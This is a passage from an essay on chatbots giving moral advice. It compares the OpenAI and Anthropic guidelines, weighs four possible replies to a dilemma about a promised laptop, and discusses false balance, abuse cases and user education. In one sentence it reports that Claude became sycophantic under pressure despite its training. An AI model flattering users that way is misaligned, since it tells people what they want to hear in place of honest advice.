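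Telling users that it has no opinions is a poor way for a chatbot to discourage the belief that it is a neutral calculator, since some users already trust chatbots for that reason. Unlike a coin flip, a chatbot's answer can also be mistaken for a considered judgment.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude moved away from a list of rules. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes it as teaching the chatbot how to think as well as what to do. Under the constitution, Claude should treat ethics as an open field of inquiry, with humility and without settling on one moral theory. Claude should also support people's independent thinking, but people may rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming.

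The constitution compares Claude's role on divisive political and social questions to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. Claude should give balanced information and generally not volunteer its opinion. If asked for its view, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies when reasonable people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. The constitution also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear.

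OpenAI and Anthropic both want balance on contested questions, plain answers on clear ones and users who think for themselves. They differ more in how they pursue these goals. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as concerned with character and virtue. The companies have also differed on what a model should say when it withholds a view. If the model says it has a view but prefers not to share it, users are less likely to think it has no values, though they may find the reply irritating.

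Neither company seems to give a clear rule for ordinary dilemmas such as the laptop. The case for reticence is weaker here than on hot-button issues, but reasonable people still disagree about these dilemmas. It is also unclear when a model should ask for the user's view before giving its own, or whether it should mention that its developer shaped the values behind its advice. Neither document sets a measurable target, such as how much less often people should follow bad advice than good.

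Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. This matters for moral advice because people seldom need help with easy cases. Models also don't always behave as their developers intend. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to Newsroom America, and Anthropic found that Claude became sycophantic more often under pressure, despite its training.

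### Four replies about the laptop

The choices are easier to compare on one case. Suppose the seller in the laptop dilemma, a woman who has promised it to her uncle for $200 but could get $300 online, asks a chatbot what to do. It could reply in any of these ways:

| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Sell it to your uncle for $200. |
| Verdict with reasons | Sell it to your uncle for $200. You agreed on a price, he may have stopped looking for another laptop, and his trust is probably worth more to you than $100. |
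| Balanced survey | Some people would say that a deal is a deal, especially within a family. Others would say that you didn't know what it was worth, and that an uncle would want you to get a fair price. It also matters how much you need the $100. |
| Question-led | What would you do if you had to decide now? Has your uncle made plans that depend on the laptop? If he had found a cheaper one after agreeing to buy yours, would you expect him to go through with the deal? |

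The verdict alone would probably influence her, since unexplained advice influenced people in the third study by Landes and colleagues. But that advice favoured selling online, so the effect here might be smaller.

The average shift would probably be similar or slightly larger with reasons. The reasons would be more useful than a bare verdict if they didn't fit her case, because she could check them. For example, if her uncle already has two laptops and plans to resell this one, she can see that the second reason fails and reconsider.

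The balanced survey recommends neither option, so it would probably cause little or no average shift, but shifts in opposite directions could offset each other in that average. If she wants the $100, she may take the second sentence as permission, much as people in Cheng's experiments often took neutral replies as approval. If she already feels guilty, she may notice only the first sentence. Researchers would need to know what she was inclined to do beforehand and whether the survey made her more confident about it.

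The effect of the question-led reply is the hardest to predict. Its last question favours keeping the deal, because most people would expect the uncle to honour it. If she answers honestly, she should be able to explain her decision better than after a bare verdict, but she may just close the window. The questions might also lead her to tell her uncle about the $300 and ask whether he minds, an option the other replies leave out. A slider from selfish to generous couldn't record this better solution.

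A developer can combine these. The chatbot could ask what she is inclined to do and whether her uncle is relying on the deal, then advise her to keep it unless he would be just as happy with another laptop. From that exception she learns something about when the advice stops applying, which she wouldn't learn from a bare verdict. This mixed reply seems the most promising for everyday dilemmas, but it is untested. The chatbot should drop the questions if she says she only wants a quick opinion.

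### When balance goes wrong

A balanced reply may make the chatbot seem more like a neutral calculator. In Hall's study of political answers, telling models to be neutral made them seem less biased. A user who trusts the balanced tone may stop asking which considerations the chatbot left out. The chatbot can reduce this risk by saying that its list is a selection and by naming the main value judgment, which in the laptop case is how much a family promise should count against money.

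Tone can affect trust in other ways. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao in which 447 people in China chatted with a warm or a formal chatbot and then read its response to a moral dilemma. When the stakes were low, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy. In life-or-death cases, they attributed more moral agency and feeling to the formal one, particularly if it recommended accepting a smaller harm to prevent a greater one. The study measured impressions, not whether people followed the advice, but it suggests that a developer could make a chatbot seem morally wiser by matching its tone to the stakes, without improving its advice.

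Balance is also misleading when one side is plainly wrong. If a man asks whether he may read his adult daughter's private messages because he pays her phone bill, a reply that gives equal space to both sides makes his position look more respectable than it is. Both companies accept this in principle, but it is hard to decide which questions have clear answers, since a consensus can be wrong, as it once was about slavery.

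A chatbot could decide whether to give a verdict by checking whether different moral theories agree. It could consult five simulated philosophers like those in Lee's study, then give a plain verdict if they all agree and a survey of their views if they don't. This would handle the daughter's messages well, but it wouldn't catch an error that all five shared, and someone would still have to choose the philosophers.

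Withholding a view does the most harm to people who need one. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her husband keeps her wages and checks her phone, and asks whether she is being selfish for wanting her own bank account. She may be asking because he has worn down her confidence in her own judgment. It would be unkind to ask her what fairness means to her, and a balanced overview of marital finances could harm her. She needs to hear that wanting her own account isn't selfish, that his behaviour is a common form of abuse, and where she can get help.

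This is difficult for developers because the people who most need a clear answer may also be the most easily swayed by a bad one, as Ikeda's results weakly suggest. A sensible policy would be to give verdicts more readily when the moral question is clear and delay would do harm, and to hold back more when reasonable people disagree and the user has time. The man with the ticket has until Saturday, so there is time to ask him a question or two.

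The chatbot may still misjudge which case it faces. It has only one side of the story, and a controlling husband could describe himself as the victim. It can reduce the damage by making its verdict conditional on the user's account being accurate, and by being slower to condemn an absent person than to reassure the user that a modest wish is reasonable.

### Teaching users instead

Developers could also leave the chatbot's replies unchanged and teach people to use them better. Jørgensen quotes Ostermaier's argument that transparency isn't enough and that education in the responsible use of AI should start at school. Users should ask a chatbot for the case against a view as well as the case for it, check with another chatbot, search for information themselves and perhaps talk to other people.

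Some of these four habits suit moral questions better than others. Asking for the opposite case is quick and useful, especially with a model that tends to support the user. A search can correct factual mistakes but not moral ones, and a second chatbot may share the first one's faults. Talking to other people is probably the best option, particularly if one of them is the person the decision affects. The woman with the laptop, for example, could learn more by calling her uncle than by asking more chatbots.

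Education applies to every company's model, including those whose developers have no interest in reducing deference. It also lets people get a direct answer when they want one. But it is slow, it doesn't reach most adults, and there is little evidence that lessons of this kind change how people respond to moral advice. Short warnings have mostly failed, and a lesson that is just a longer warning may fail too.

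Another obstacle is that people are poor at noticing their own reactions, so telling pupils to watch for a chatbot's influence won't help much. Teachers could demonstrate that influence instead. Pupils could write down their answers to the laptop dilemma, read some advice, and answer again, without knowing that the two halves of the class had received opposite advice. They could then compare the two halves' answers on the board and see how far the advice had moved them.

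Writing down an answer first would also work outside the classroom. Before he opens the chatbot, the man with the ticket could write "go to the match" or "help her move", with one line saying why. If he changes his mind afterwards, he can reread his reason and ask what the chatbot said to answer it.
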